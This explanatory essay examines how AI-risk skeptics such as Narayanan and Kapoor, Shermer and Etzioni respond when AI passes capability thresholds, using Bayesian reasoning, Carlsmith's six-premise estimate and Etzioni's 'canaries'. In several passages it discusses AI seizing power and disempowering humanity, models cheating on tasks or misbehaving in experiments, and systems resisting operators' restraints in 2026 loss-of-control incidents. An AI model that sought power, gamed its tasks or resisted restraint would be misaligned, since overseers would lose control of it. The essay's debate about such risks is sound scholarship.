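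Other parts of their view do depend on limits to what AI can do. They start from the premise that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April in which AI companies automate their own research, replied that there was no particular reason evolution would have brought humans to the limit of forecasting skill. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never meant unaided human brains. They think forecasting differs from chess because huge amounts of computation bring little advantage, and well-trained people with simple tools can already get nearly all the achievable accuracy. AI could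 prove this wrong by forecasting much more accurately than those people.

The *AI 2027* team's main objection is that the limits will not last. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make every calculation about what AI can't do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by redesigning itself. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that their policy advice may be correct but calls it "deeply wrong" to think that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

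### What would count against Narayanan and Kapoor

GPT-5 disappointed many users when OpenAI released it in August 2025, and interest in *AI as Normal Technology* surged. Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the new support. They wrote that their framework predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a weak model nor "a new breakthrough announced tomorrow" should change whether people agreed with them. They made this point more than a year before the Riemann proof, when the opposite position would have won them readers, so it is hard to accuse them of inventing it to explain away the proof.

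They did name developments that would change their minds. In the conversation with Cotra, Narayanan accepted several:

- a general personal assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, that could send emails and book flights well enough for him to want to use it
- an agent reliable enough to plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell
- a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, that an AI had learned mostly in the lab
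- AI systems inside AI companies that rapidly gained broad authority, for example to lead teams and move large sums of money
- a shift in cybersecurity that favored attackers as AI improved

The first four are about speed. Narayanan thinks AI has to learn from real tasks in real organizations, which takes time, and any of these developments would suggest that it can skip much of that process. They are also relevant to danger. Narayanan confirmed to Cotra that he was assuming defenders would keep up with attackers and clear warnings would come before it was too late. Fast, sudden progress would undermine the second assumption. So a few capability thresholds were conditions for changing his mind, though they were practical achievements rather than exam scores.

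Narayanan's condition about a personal assistant has a date, which makes it unusually easy to hold him to. But the assistant also has to be good enough that he would want it, so only he can say whether an agent of 2026 qualifies. The condition about AI companies is harder to check. Cotra herself said that outsiders would need a crystal ball to see how much authority the companies were giving their systems, and she and Narayanan both wanted rules that would force the companies to disclose it.

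The cybersecurity condition concerns harm most directly. Narayanan said that a shift in favor of attackers would suggest a level of capability at which "we should consider where to apply the brakes". Cotra also asked him to imagine a trial showing that AI could talk random high-school students through making smallpox. He said he would first want controls on the necessary materials, but could see a case for some kind of pause if the evidence was strong and freely available models were well behind the best ones. If those models were close behind, he said, a pause would make no difference.

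In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It defined strong AGI as something like "humans in the cloud", meaning systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that their view of AI as normal technology would have failed or stopped being useful if anyone built and deployed such systems within the next decade.

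Both camps also agreed in advance that benchmark scores would not settle the dispute. They thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat human experts on every benchmark the leading companies were then reporting, including Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think high scores on such tests mean that AI can do the corresponding jobs. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Critics who now cite a benchmark result against them are therefore citing something they said they expected.

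Both camps expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. A year after that forecast, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's involvement leaves some room to dispute whether the discovery was independent, but the forecast now looks much too cautious. However, the *AI 2027* camp made the same mistake, and neither camp had said that such a discovery would be a reason to abandon its view of the danger.

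Even their clearest condition may be difficult to apply. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that people may not know whether someone has built AGI, even afterwards. They regard AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, and they think their framework could survive if strong AGI came gradually. A critic who said the threshold had been passed could be told that it hadn't, or that it had been passed slowly enough for the framework to survive. The ten-year limit and the requirement that the systems be in use make the condition easier to apply. They were less definite about recursive self-improvement. They do not expect it to produce superintelligence, but they conceded in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens.

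The joint statement also narrows the disagreement over safety. Both camps said that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it from having enough power to cause a catastrophe. *AI 2027* expects other methods of control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to keep helping. Capability therefore matters to Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because controls that work on a weak system might not work on a strong one. The behavior of AI systems when their operators try to restrain them would test this view, and Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in September 2026, after that year's loss-of-control incidents.

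### Falling back on a second reason

A skeptic with several independent reasons can see them refuted one at a time and never change position. The skeptic might say first that AI is too weak, then that it spreads too slowly, then that it has no desire to dominate, and by the time the last reason fails it may be too late to do anything. This isn't moving the goalposts by the definition used here, because the skeptic gives a reason each time, but it looks the same to anyone who has spent years refuting the earlier reasons. Such critics are right to see a fault in offering reasons that have no influence on what one believes, which a person can do.

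Suppose Carol has three independent reasons for thinking AI will not cause a catastrophe. Any one of them would be enough, and she is 90 percent sure of each. A catastrophe requires all three to be wrong, so she should put its probability at 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If events refute the first reason, the probability rises to one in a hundred, and if they also refute the second, it rises to one in ten. Carol can still truthfully say that she expects things to go well, but by her own figures a catastrophe is now a hundred times more likely. If she is as calm as when she started, her calm never depended on the first two reasons.

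Even this is generous to Carol, because it treats her reasons as fully independent. If she was 90 percent sure of two claims about AI and both were wrong, that is evidence that she is overconfident about AI, so she should trust her third claim less.

A skeptic can legitimately fall back on another reason if they had put it on record before the first one failed, and if it would support the conclusion without the first. Pinker's argument about goals meets both conditions, because he published it in 2015 and it does not depend on AI being weak or progressing slowly. His argument about safeguards meets only the first condition, because it was on record just as early but depended on slow progress.

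Shermer (2017), in *Apocalypse A.I.*, shows how easily several reasons can turn out to be fewer. Michael Shermer, a science writer who made his name debunking pseudoscience, gave four grounds for doubting that AI would destroy humanity:

1. Every doomsday story needs a long chain of ifs to come true.
2. AI has developed slowly, which leaves time to build in checks.
3. The stories project human psychology onto machines, as Pinker had argued.
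4. An AI that wanted things would have emotions, and so people could punish it for bad behavior.

The second ground is a doubt about timing. The first also depends on capability, because the chain Shermer quoted from the engineer Alan Winfield starts with people building human-level AI, which then comes to understand and improve itself. If each of Winfield's five ifs has an even chance, the whole chain has a probability of about 3 percent. If progress makes the first three certain, the probability is 25 percent. The fourth ground assumes that people will be strong enough to punish the AI. Only Pinker's point would be unaffected by a great leap in ability. Shermer could fairly fall back on it, since he had cited it in 2017, but he had ended his column by assuring readers that gradual progress left "plenty of time" for fail-safe systems, which would no longer hold if progress stopped being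 gradual.

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view of jobs but rejected their view of risk. Average economic growth and low unemployment persuaded him that AI was so far behaving like a normal technology in the labor market, but he thought its dangers in cybersecurity and biology were abnormal enough to justify keeping some products off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society can prepare. They said it had never depended on slow adoption, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organization to change its habits.

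Narayanan and Kapoor had held this position for a year, though it may sound like a retreat. Narayanan had discussed the balance between attackers and defenders with Cotra in April 2025, and the September restatement had separated economics from safety. The history of automated tools also supports the argument. For years, these tools have been better than people at finding certain software flaws, and anyone could download them. Defenders put them to good use, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that earlier changes of this kind had been painful, with 15-year-olds bringing down major shopping sites, and that AI might upset the balance again. They named schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems most at risk.

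They would still propose the same remedy. They want governments to pay for better defenses, and they say that restricting the best models gains a few months at most because freely available models are so close behind. This is consistent with what Narayanan told Cotra about pauses. While the gap stays that small, evidence of danger in cybersecurity or biology could make them much more worried without making them support restrictions, so critics are wrong to treat their opposition to restrictions as proof that nothing worries them.

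A reason that a skeptic thinks of only after the first one fails may still be true, because people sometimes learn from a bad prediction why they were right about something else. But readers should not trust the new reason just because they had come to trust the old one. If a columnist spent ten years telling readers that AI was too stupid to be dangerous and now tells them that it is too obedient, the second claim is new to them, and they should ask for the evidence.

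## The view that every met threshold calls for some change, in proportion

Carol, the imaginary skeptic with three reasons for calm, had to raise her estimate of the danger each time events refuted one of them, even though she could still expect things to go well. On a graded view of capability thresholds, the same reasoning extends to everyone, so most people who doubted that AI would pass a test should think a catastrophe at least slightly more likely when it does. How much more likely depends on how much of their calm came from doubting AI's abilities.

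The formula that separated Ann from Bob gives the size of the change, once it has a date in it:

P(catastrophe) = P(capable AI by a date) × P(catastrophe given capable AI)

This ignores catastrophes that need no capable AI, such as a crude program that launches missiles by mistake. Four more invented people make their estimates before and after a run of striking results:

| Person | Before | After |
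|---|---|---|
| Dana, who doubts only the timing | 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% |
| Ed, who has both doubts | 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2% | 0.6 × 0.02 = 1.2% |
| Fay, who doubts only the risk | 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.09% | 1 × 0.001 = 0.1% |
| Gus, who also learns reassuring facts about how AI behaves | 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% | 0.6 × 0.03 = 1.8% |

Dana always gave humanity even odds of surviving capable AI. She was calm only because she thought it had a 2 percent chance of arriving by the date. She now puts that chance at 60 percent, which makes her estimate of the risk of catastrophe thirty times higher, so she should change her conclusion. She could keep it if she found capable AI to be safer than she had supposed, but she would need a new argument for that.

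Ed's estimate rises sixfold, but only to 1.2 percent. He can still truthfully tell people that a catastrophe is unlikely, though not that nothing has changed.

Fay, like Bob, expected capable AI all along, so she learned very little from the results. A result that affects only the first factor can't raise anyone's estimate above their conditional risk, which for Fay is one in a thousand. Critics who find that number absurd should argue against it directly. The philosopher David Thorstad is a real skeptic of her kind. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he examines the leading defenses of the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. He argues that none of them establishes a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity, and an AI proving a theorem would not repair those defenses.

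Gus has the most to explain. His new view of AI's progress would by itself have raised his overall estimate from 2 percent to 12, and the estimate fell only because he also cut his conditional risk from 20 percent to 3. That is legitimate if the facts that reassured him are good enough, so he should say what they are. *My AI Vibes are Shifting*, a forum post that reports a drop from about 5 percent to 1, shows how hard such a claim can be to check. Its reasons included the public's growing dislike of AI and the spread of AI revenue among many companies, which might make them easier to govern. They also included a sense that AGI was moving further away, which bears on AI's progress rather than on the conditional risk. A commenter couldn't see how these reasons added up to that drop.

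Results about capability can also change the conditional risk. *Asking Some of the Right Questions* reproduces an exchange in which Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, asked Scott Alexander what would shift his estimate over the next 18 months. Alexander said he would worry more if progress sped up, if models misbehaved in less contrived experiments, or if they cheated more on their tasks. The post adds a longer answer of its own, which says superintelligence would be more dangerous if AI was especially good at coding and AI research compared with its other skills. If so, Fay should change her view more when AI meets a threshold in AI research than when it meets one in pure mathematics. She may also need to change it somewhat if capable AI will come sooner than she expected, because people will have less time to prepare.

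### Raising an estimate and deciding to act

People can agree on a probability and disagree about what to do. Alexander told Krishnan that removing a 10 percent chance of human extinction would be worth another 25 to 50 years of ordinary human problems. *Asking Some of the Right Questions* puts the risk from superintelligence between 60 and 90 percent, and its author had signed a call to ban superintelligence. But if the risk were at most 10 percent, the author would not have signed and could have understood people who wanted to press on.

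Chappell complains that when other philosophers dismiss AI risk, he usually can't tell whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it even though it isn't. Ed could have called the risk negligible at 0.2 percent, but at 1.2 percent he would probably have to argue that people should ignore it anyway, which is a claim about how to make decisions rather than about AI.

Probabilities change gradually, but rules for action often have cutoffs. Colbourn (2026), in *AI risk timelines*, argues that the deadline for a global treaty against superintelligence should be the date by which AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving, not the 50 percent date most people use. In January 2026 he thought the 10 percent date was that year. Someone whose estimate rises from 9 to 11 percent has learned very little, but under Colbourn's rule they should start demanding a treaty. Fay's estimate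 might have justified a good deal of safety research even before the results, since roughly one chance in a thousand of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of about eight million lives.

### How much a single test can show

The table takes the jump to 60 percent for granted. Whether one test could justify it depends on how surprising the pass would have been if capable AI were still far off. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

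odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a pass if capable AI is near, divided by the probability of a pass if it is not. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 10 percent chance that capable AI is near, or odds of 1 to 9. She gives AI a 60 percent chance of passing the test if capable AI is near and a 20 percent chance if it is not. The ratio is 3, so a pass changes the odds to 3 to 9, and her probability rises to 25 percent.

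She would need a ratio of 13.5 to reach 60 percent. A second test with a ratio of 3 would bring her to 50 percent and a third to 75, provided that each pass was independent evidence. Passes are often related, however. If one new training method lets a model win a mathematics contest in July and a harder one in August, the second win adds little new evidence. Dana, who started at 2 percent, would need a combined ratio of about 74 to reach 60 percent, or roughly four independent passes with a ratio of 3 each.

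A test that narrow systems can pass has a likelihood ratio near 1. Suppose AI would have a 95 percent chance of passing if capable AI were near, and a 90 percent chance if capable AI were far off, because a specialized program could do the job. A pass then raises the skeptic's probability that capable AI is near from 10 percent to about 10.5 percent. So it is sometimes fair to say that a test turned out not to matter, as it was when Yudkowsky said this about Deep Blue's chess.

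The objection that a threshold measures the wrong thing is fairest from people who raised it before the threshold was met. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor discussed a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters had collectively put the chance at 96 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but were unmoved by it, because the question measured intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

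Someone who used to say that no machine could pass a test without general intelligence is in a weaker position. They gave a narrow program almost no chance of passing, which makes the ratio very large. They can still lower it by showing that the machine passed by a narrow method, but this is hard to argue for the Riemann proof, since Claude is a general-purpose model.

A pass and a failure need not be equally strong evidence. With the 95 and 90 percent figures, a failure would have been twice as likely if capable AI was far off, so it would have lowered the skeptic's 10 percent to about 5. She could consistently treat a failure as good evidence that AI was weak and a pass as hardly any evidence that it was strong. This asymmetry is normal when passing a test is necessary for capable AI but not sufficient, though critics may suspect her of moving the goalposts.

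People who expected AI to meet a threshold also have less reason to change their views when it does. Someone who was 90 percent sure that AI would pass can't raise any other estimate by more than a ninth of its previous value because it did. So the people who should change their views the most are those who were surprised by the pass.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published an estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the danger of AI seizing power by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true.

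1. People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science and strategy, and that makes plans and understands what power would gain it: 65 percent.
2. They have strong incentives to build it: 80 percent.
3. AI that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would but still looks attractive to use: 40 percent.
4. Some AI in use seeks power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65 percent.
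5. This grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity: 40 percent.
6. That is an existential catastrophe: 95 percent.

The product is about 5 percent. If the first premise were certain, as it would be once such AI existed, the product would be 7.9 percent. The rapid spread of AI agents also supports the second premise, and if both were certain the product would be 9.9 percent. So meeting thresholds that are only about whether people can and will build such systems could at most double Carlsmith's original estimate. The rest of the estimate depends on matters such as how people respond to early accidents. He expected many warnings before any trillion-dollar disaster, and he thought that even damage on that scale, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, was far from the end of human control. He also doubted that any capability threshold was both necessary and sufficient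 for the danger.

By May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to above 10 percent, a larger increase than the first premise could explain. In November 2025, in a post about leaving to work for Anthropic, he gave a "double-digit" probability that AI would destroy humanity's future.

Carlsmith had explained the change in a May 2023 essay. He divided his 5 percent estimate by the 65 percent he had given the first premise, and saw that this implied he would be about 92 percent confident of safety once machines could outdo humans at science, strategy and persuasion. He expected to be more frightened than that. He wasn't sure that any new evidence had justified raising his estimate, and thought he might have been wrong in 2021.

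The essay also argues that consistency limits how much more worried someone can expect to become. Nobody should think it more than 50 percent likely that their estimate will later double, or more than 10 percent likely that it will grow tenfold. Thorstad had once put the probability of doom at one in five million. By this rule, Carlsmith pointed out, he should have been at least 99.99 percent sure of never seeing evidence that would take him above 0.2 percent. The same rule means that people who expect a threshold to be met should already have much of the worry that meeting it would bring. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure that a coming model will be frighteningly clever, and would put doom at 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it isn't. Even if they feel calm, their estimate today should be 42 percent.

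Some increases are predictable and still reasonable. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which you are in a boat and 80 percent sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, you think it has a 10 percent chance of being big enough to kill you. If the river is safe, you expect to see a sign saying so after a mile. Your risk of death is 8 percent now, and it will rise to 10 percent if you don't see one. Fay's situation is similar. If she passed that point without seeing a sign and raised her estimate to 50 percent, she would either have new evidence about the size of the waterfall or never have believed her old figure.

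Carlsmith admits that fear can mislead when its object is near. A person with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on board, and should not raise their estimate of the risk in advance. On AI, he trusts his future self, who will know more. A risk skeptic could answer that being unnerved by a clever machine is more like the phobia, and that the way to settle the disagreement is to ask what the machine did that was dangerous.

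Carlsmith's method has known weaknesses. People are reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, so adding premises tends to lower the product. He tried a version with three premises and still got about 5 percent, though he had already seen the first answer. Eli, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objected that the breakdown treats the task as avoiding a catastrophe when it should be reaching a state in which one is extremely unlikely, and that this probably makes everyone's estimates too low. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses for each premise gave answers ranging from about 1 percent to about 40 percent.

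A more recent example shows how little of a change in an estimate may come from new evidence. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, published in 2026, goes through eleven claims, any one of which would spare humanity if true. Its author had expected fast progress, so a year of breakthroughs raised the estimate based on these claims only from 37.5 percent to 42.2. The author became more hopeful on one point, because the year's accidents had come as warnings before any catastrophe. But the headline figure, which also allows for other people's opinions, rose from 3.38 percent to 17.42, mainly because the author dropped some earlier discounts and cut the weight given to superforecasters, whose estimates are far lower, from 80 percent to 60. The author calls the 60 percent weight "largely arbitrary".

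### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that guesses like this should have no influence on public policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid from physics and from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. That leaves personal judgment, and well-informed people's estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

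A good track record is also little reason to trust a forecaster's estimates of rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousand times over, but exposing the fault would take around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

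*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* goes further, arguing that the probability of something that has never happened depends on the language the forecaster uses to describe the possibilities, and that averaging many models does not remove this dependence. The complaint is not confined to skeptics. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* says that the world is in danger, but strongly objects to the habit of trading probabilities of doom and calls for people to argue about ideas instead.

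Molly Hickman (2024), who works for Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare and unique events can be useful, even for policy. Hickman argued that stating beliefs as probabilities lets people see who has been right about AI's progress and can complement methods such as scenario planning. This is a good defense of forecasts about milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor also value, but it does not solve the problem of the two forecasters. A reader of their essay made a stronger reply, that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They answer that whoever wants to limit people's freedom has the burden of proof, but that is a principle about government and gives a private skeptic no reason to stay calm.

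The graded view doesn't require a reliable estimate of the risk. As long as a person's conditional risk stays the same, it cancels out when they compare their old and new estimates. Ed's estimate rose sixfold because 0.6 is six times 0.1, and it would have done so whether he put his conditional risk at 2 percent or at 0.002 percent. He therefore can't justify making no change at all by saying that the danger is impossible to quantify. However, six times an unknown number is still unknown, so the formula can show that Ed should worry more than he did, but not that he should be alarmed.

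People deserve some leniency when they revise very small probabilities without new evidence. Carlsmith imagines someone pestered for the probability that the next president will be a potato, who says one in 10⁵⁰ and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. A skeptic who once casually said "one in a million" about AI and now says "one in a hundred" may likewise be thinking about the question properly for the first time. Carlsmith would rather such people said "oops" than kept the old number for consistency.

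## What Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng said would change their minds, and what they said later

A skeptic's response to a passed test is easier to judge if the skeptic said beforehand which achievements would matter. In 2020 Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, named four achievements that would warn that human-level AI was approaching. He called them canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air. He wrote that until the canaries started dying, Andrew Ng was right to compare fear of evil AI to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google and Baidu, never gave a list of his own. AI has since accomplished at least one of Etzioni's four achievements, and in the autumn of 2026 both men were still publicly disagreeing with people who fear AI.

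### A survey about dates

Etzioni's objections go back at least to December 2014, when he answered warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. In an essay quoted in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he wrote that the popular dystopian vision of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". He compared an AI that began pursuing its own purposes to a calculator that began making its own calculations. This doubt about risk, much like Pinker's argument about goals, doesn't depend on AI being weak. But Etzioni added that the field was at a very early stage and that programs could not yet pass science tests for fourth-graders. A LessWrong reader who shared the essay in *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us* took its main point to be "AGI won't happen, at least not any time soon".

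That summary was a little unfair to the essay, but it fits what Etzioni published next. In 2016 he asked fellows of the main American association of AI researchers when they thought AI would reach superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows, or 41 percent of those he asked, replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 percent said never. Etzioni's article about the results was headlined "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

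Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that the survey hadn't asked anyone about a threat. Etzioni had called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and so counted anyone who chose a later date as unworried. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey. He and Dafoe observed that the same figures would support a headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Bostrom, whose book Etzioni was attacking, had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about harm. More than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or worse.

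Dafoe and Russell were right about the survey. Its results didn't show whether researchers who thought superintelligence was distant also thought it would be deadly or harmless. Bostrom's question had a milder fault, since "on balance bad" includes many outcomes less severe than extinction. In a published response, Etzioni apologized for quoting a researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he defended his article as a source of unique data. He didn't explain why estimates of when superintelligence would arrive should settle whether it would be dangerous.

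Etzioni was more open about timing in an interview with Inverse, where he called malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years or more, but neither urgent nor imminent. According to the same article, AI programs routinely failed an eighth-grade science test. In 2019 Aristo, a program from Etzioni's own institute, correctly answered more than 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions that had no diagrams on such a test. Etzioni had never said that this would be a reason to worry, so he had not committed himself to treating it as one. But if malevolent AI is a legitimate concern for the distant future, signs that it could arrive sooner ought to matter, and in 2020 he said what those signs would be.

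### The four canaries

In his February 2020 article, *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*, Etzioni proposed replacing speculation with an empirical question about what would alert people that superintelligence was near.

Etzioni rejected two obvious candidates. Passing the full Turing test, in which a person cannot tell a computer from a human in conversation, would come too late, because human-level AI would already have arrived. Winning at games such as Go would show too little, because people had framed the problem and designed the solution. He thought this was true of machine learning in general. He wrote that saying machines learn is like saying baby penguins know how to fish, when their parents catch the fish and put morsels into their mouths.

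These were the four canaries he proposed instead:

1. **Learning problems.** An AI formulates its own, as a teenager does who wants independence, decides to learn to drive, and then picks out parallel parking for extra practice.
2. **Self-driving cars.** They reach human-level driving, even in unusual situations such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street.
3. **AI doctors.** They interview patients, consider complications, consult other doctors, and approximate a human doctor's abilities across a wide range of tasks.
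4. **Limited Turing tests.** An assistant like Amazon's Alexa can hold "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic". When Etzioni told Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do, it had no answer.

He wrote that the learning-problem canary "does not appear to be anywhere close to dying" and called the list illustrative rather than complete.

Etzioni also wrote that when a canary died, people should design robust off-switches and identify red lines they don't want AI to cross, and that they would have "ample time" to do so before human-level AI. Without dying canaries, he considered talk of superintelligence a distraction from AI's effects on employment and from discrimination in criminal sentencing and credit scoring. He quoted Ng's remark about Mars and added, "Until the canaries start dying, he is entirely correct."

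That sentence makes the canaries a condition for concern. The death of one of the four canaries is enough to meet it, because the wording is "start dying." Etzioni promised to treat a dead canary as a reason to begin designing safeguards, which is a much weaker commitment than promising to expect a catastrophe.

In October 2020 Etzioni discussed the list with John Etchemendy, a director of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020). He now also called the canaries trip wires. He said that if they happened, AI was "a lot closer than we thought", and if they didn't, it was still decades or perhaps centuries off. He had grown tired of people telling him superintelligence could come in five years, and because it is very hard to prove a negative, he had looked for something both sides could observe. He said none of them had happened yet, but he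 didn't want anyone to be "completely complacent".

Aryeh Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, considered what else might persuade Etzioni to join those worried about AI. One possibility was evidence that the time between the canaries' deaths and AGI would be shorter than Etzioni assumed, in which case people should start worrying much sooner. Another was evidence that the probability of disaster was more than tiny. Etzioni had compared planning for very unlikely catastrophes to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should act as if God exists because the stakes are infinite. Englander thought Etzioni would drop the comparison if the odds were higher.

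### Kokotajlo's objection to waiting

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, replied to the article almost line by line in *Response to Oren Etzioni*. He accepted most of the canaries as good signs, and agreed that an AI that could do a doctor's whole job would mean that human-level AI was not far away. But he thought it was a mistake to wait for a canary to die, because if that happens only when human-level AI is close, people won't have ample time to prepare, which might take many years. He also thought it "really naive" to suppose that off-switches and red lines would be enough. Writing as Covid was spreading, he compared Etzioni to someone who would fund disease control only after a local epidemic had begun.

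Kokotajlo had found a real tension, because Etzioni began by asking for signs that superintelligence was around the corner and ended by promising plenty of time after they appeared. Etzioni could have resolved it by saying that some canaries would die decades before others, but his article gives no order and no dates. Kokotajlo also complained that Etzioni had relied on intuition. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) proposes a more systematic method, in which experts identify milestones and map how each one contributes to others. Anyone promising "ample time" needs to know how much work remains after a particular canary dies, and a map like that could show it.

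Kokotajlo responded to the point about Pascal's wager by saying that the chance of human-level AI arriving soon might be small, but it was much higher than the chance of being in a car accident today, and people still buckle their seat belts. A commenter added that some safety work is only worth doing very early, such as finding out which line of research is most likely to produce AI that people can use safely, because researchers may already have committed themselves to a different line by the time a warning sign appears.

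Kokotajlo did not foresee how soon AI would make progress on the canaries. He guessed that AI would probably not be formulating its own learning problems within ten years. Another commenter thought AI was already making progress on one canary. GPT-2 had raised the best language-model score on Winograd schemas, the kind of puzzle that had defeated Alexa, from 63 percent to 71, compared with about 92 for humans. Someone else replied that even a human-level score would be less impressive than fooling an expert in a full Turing test, because developers can tune a system to such a narrow format.

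### Which canaries have died

Of the milestones Etzioni named, AI has most clearly reached the limited Turing test. He wanted a substantive dialogue on a rich topic, and by March 2023 anybody with access to GPT-4 could have one. He had suggested that a few minutes of conversation would expose a machine's limits. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time, then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 had instructions to act like a particular kind of human, participants judged it to be the person 73 percent of the time.

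In the Stanford interview, Etzioni described a much harder test. Before chatting about movies or the weather, the program would have to take the full SAT, the American college entrance exam, including the essay. He gave the SAT as an example of something nobody should trust GPT-3 to do. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 710 out of 800 in reading and writing and 700 in mathematics. But Etzioni meant the SAT only as the start of a true Turing test, and a program would have to pass the whole test to show that human-level AI had arrived. AI has already met the much lower bar set by the canary in his article.

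Self-driving cars are harder to judge. By 2025 Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was carrying paying passengers in parts of several American cities with nobody at the wheel. But Etzioni had anticipated such limited services. He wanted companies to deploy self-driving cars as soon as they reduced accidents, and said the canary would die only when cars achieved "human-level driving". By that standard the canary seems to be still alive, despite the progress. A licensed driver can rent a car in an unfamiliar town and drive it in the rain. A car that can drive only where its maker has prepared the service doesn't match that, even if it crashes less often than people do on the same streets.

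The strongest evidence for AI doctors covers only part of the job. In a paper published in Nature in 2025, Google researchers compared AMIE, a medical chatbot, with 20 primary care doctors in text conversations with actors who played patients. AMIE diagnosed the illnesses more accurately across 159 cases. It could therefore interview a patient, as Etzioni had said an AI doctor must, but it interviewed only actors, by text, and did not examine anyone. Etzioni also asked for a wide range of tasks and for competence in "unanticipated circumstances", so a high score on selected cases would not be enough. Nor would a headline like "AI outperforms doctors", which appeared in February 2026 in The Batch (2026), a newsletter that Ng founded.

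Whether AI has met the learning-problem canary, which Etchemendy considered the best of the four, depends heavily on which of Etzioni's descriptions one uses. In the interview he listed technical steps, such as labeling the data and formulating the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. AI agents can now write the code for steps like these and run the experiments. He had asked for more in the article, where his example was a teenager who starts from a personal motivation and then decides what to learn. People still usually give AI agents their goal.

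Asking a model to invent a better way of training AI would not settle whether this canary is dead. A model that failed would look like a poor substitute for a first-rate AI researcher, but it might still be able to formulate learning problems, as people can without ever inventing a training method. Even if the model succeeded, the canary might still be alive, because the laboratory would have chosen the goal. I would call this canary nearly dead by the interview's description and still alive by the article's.

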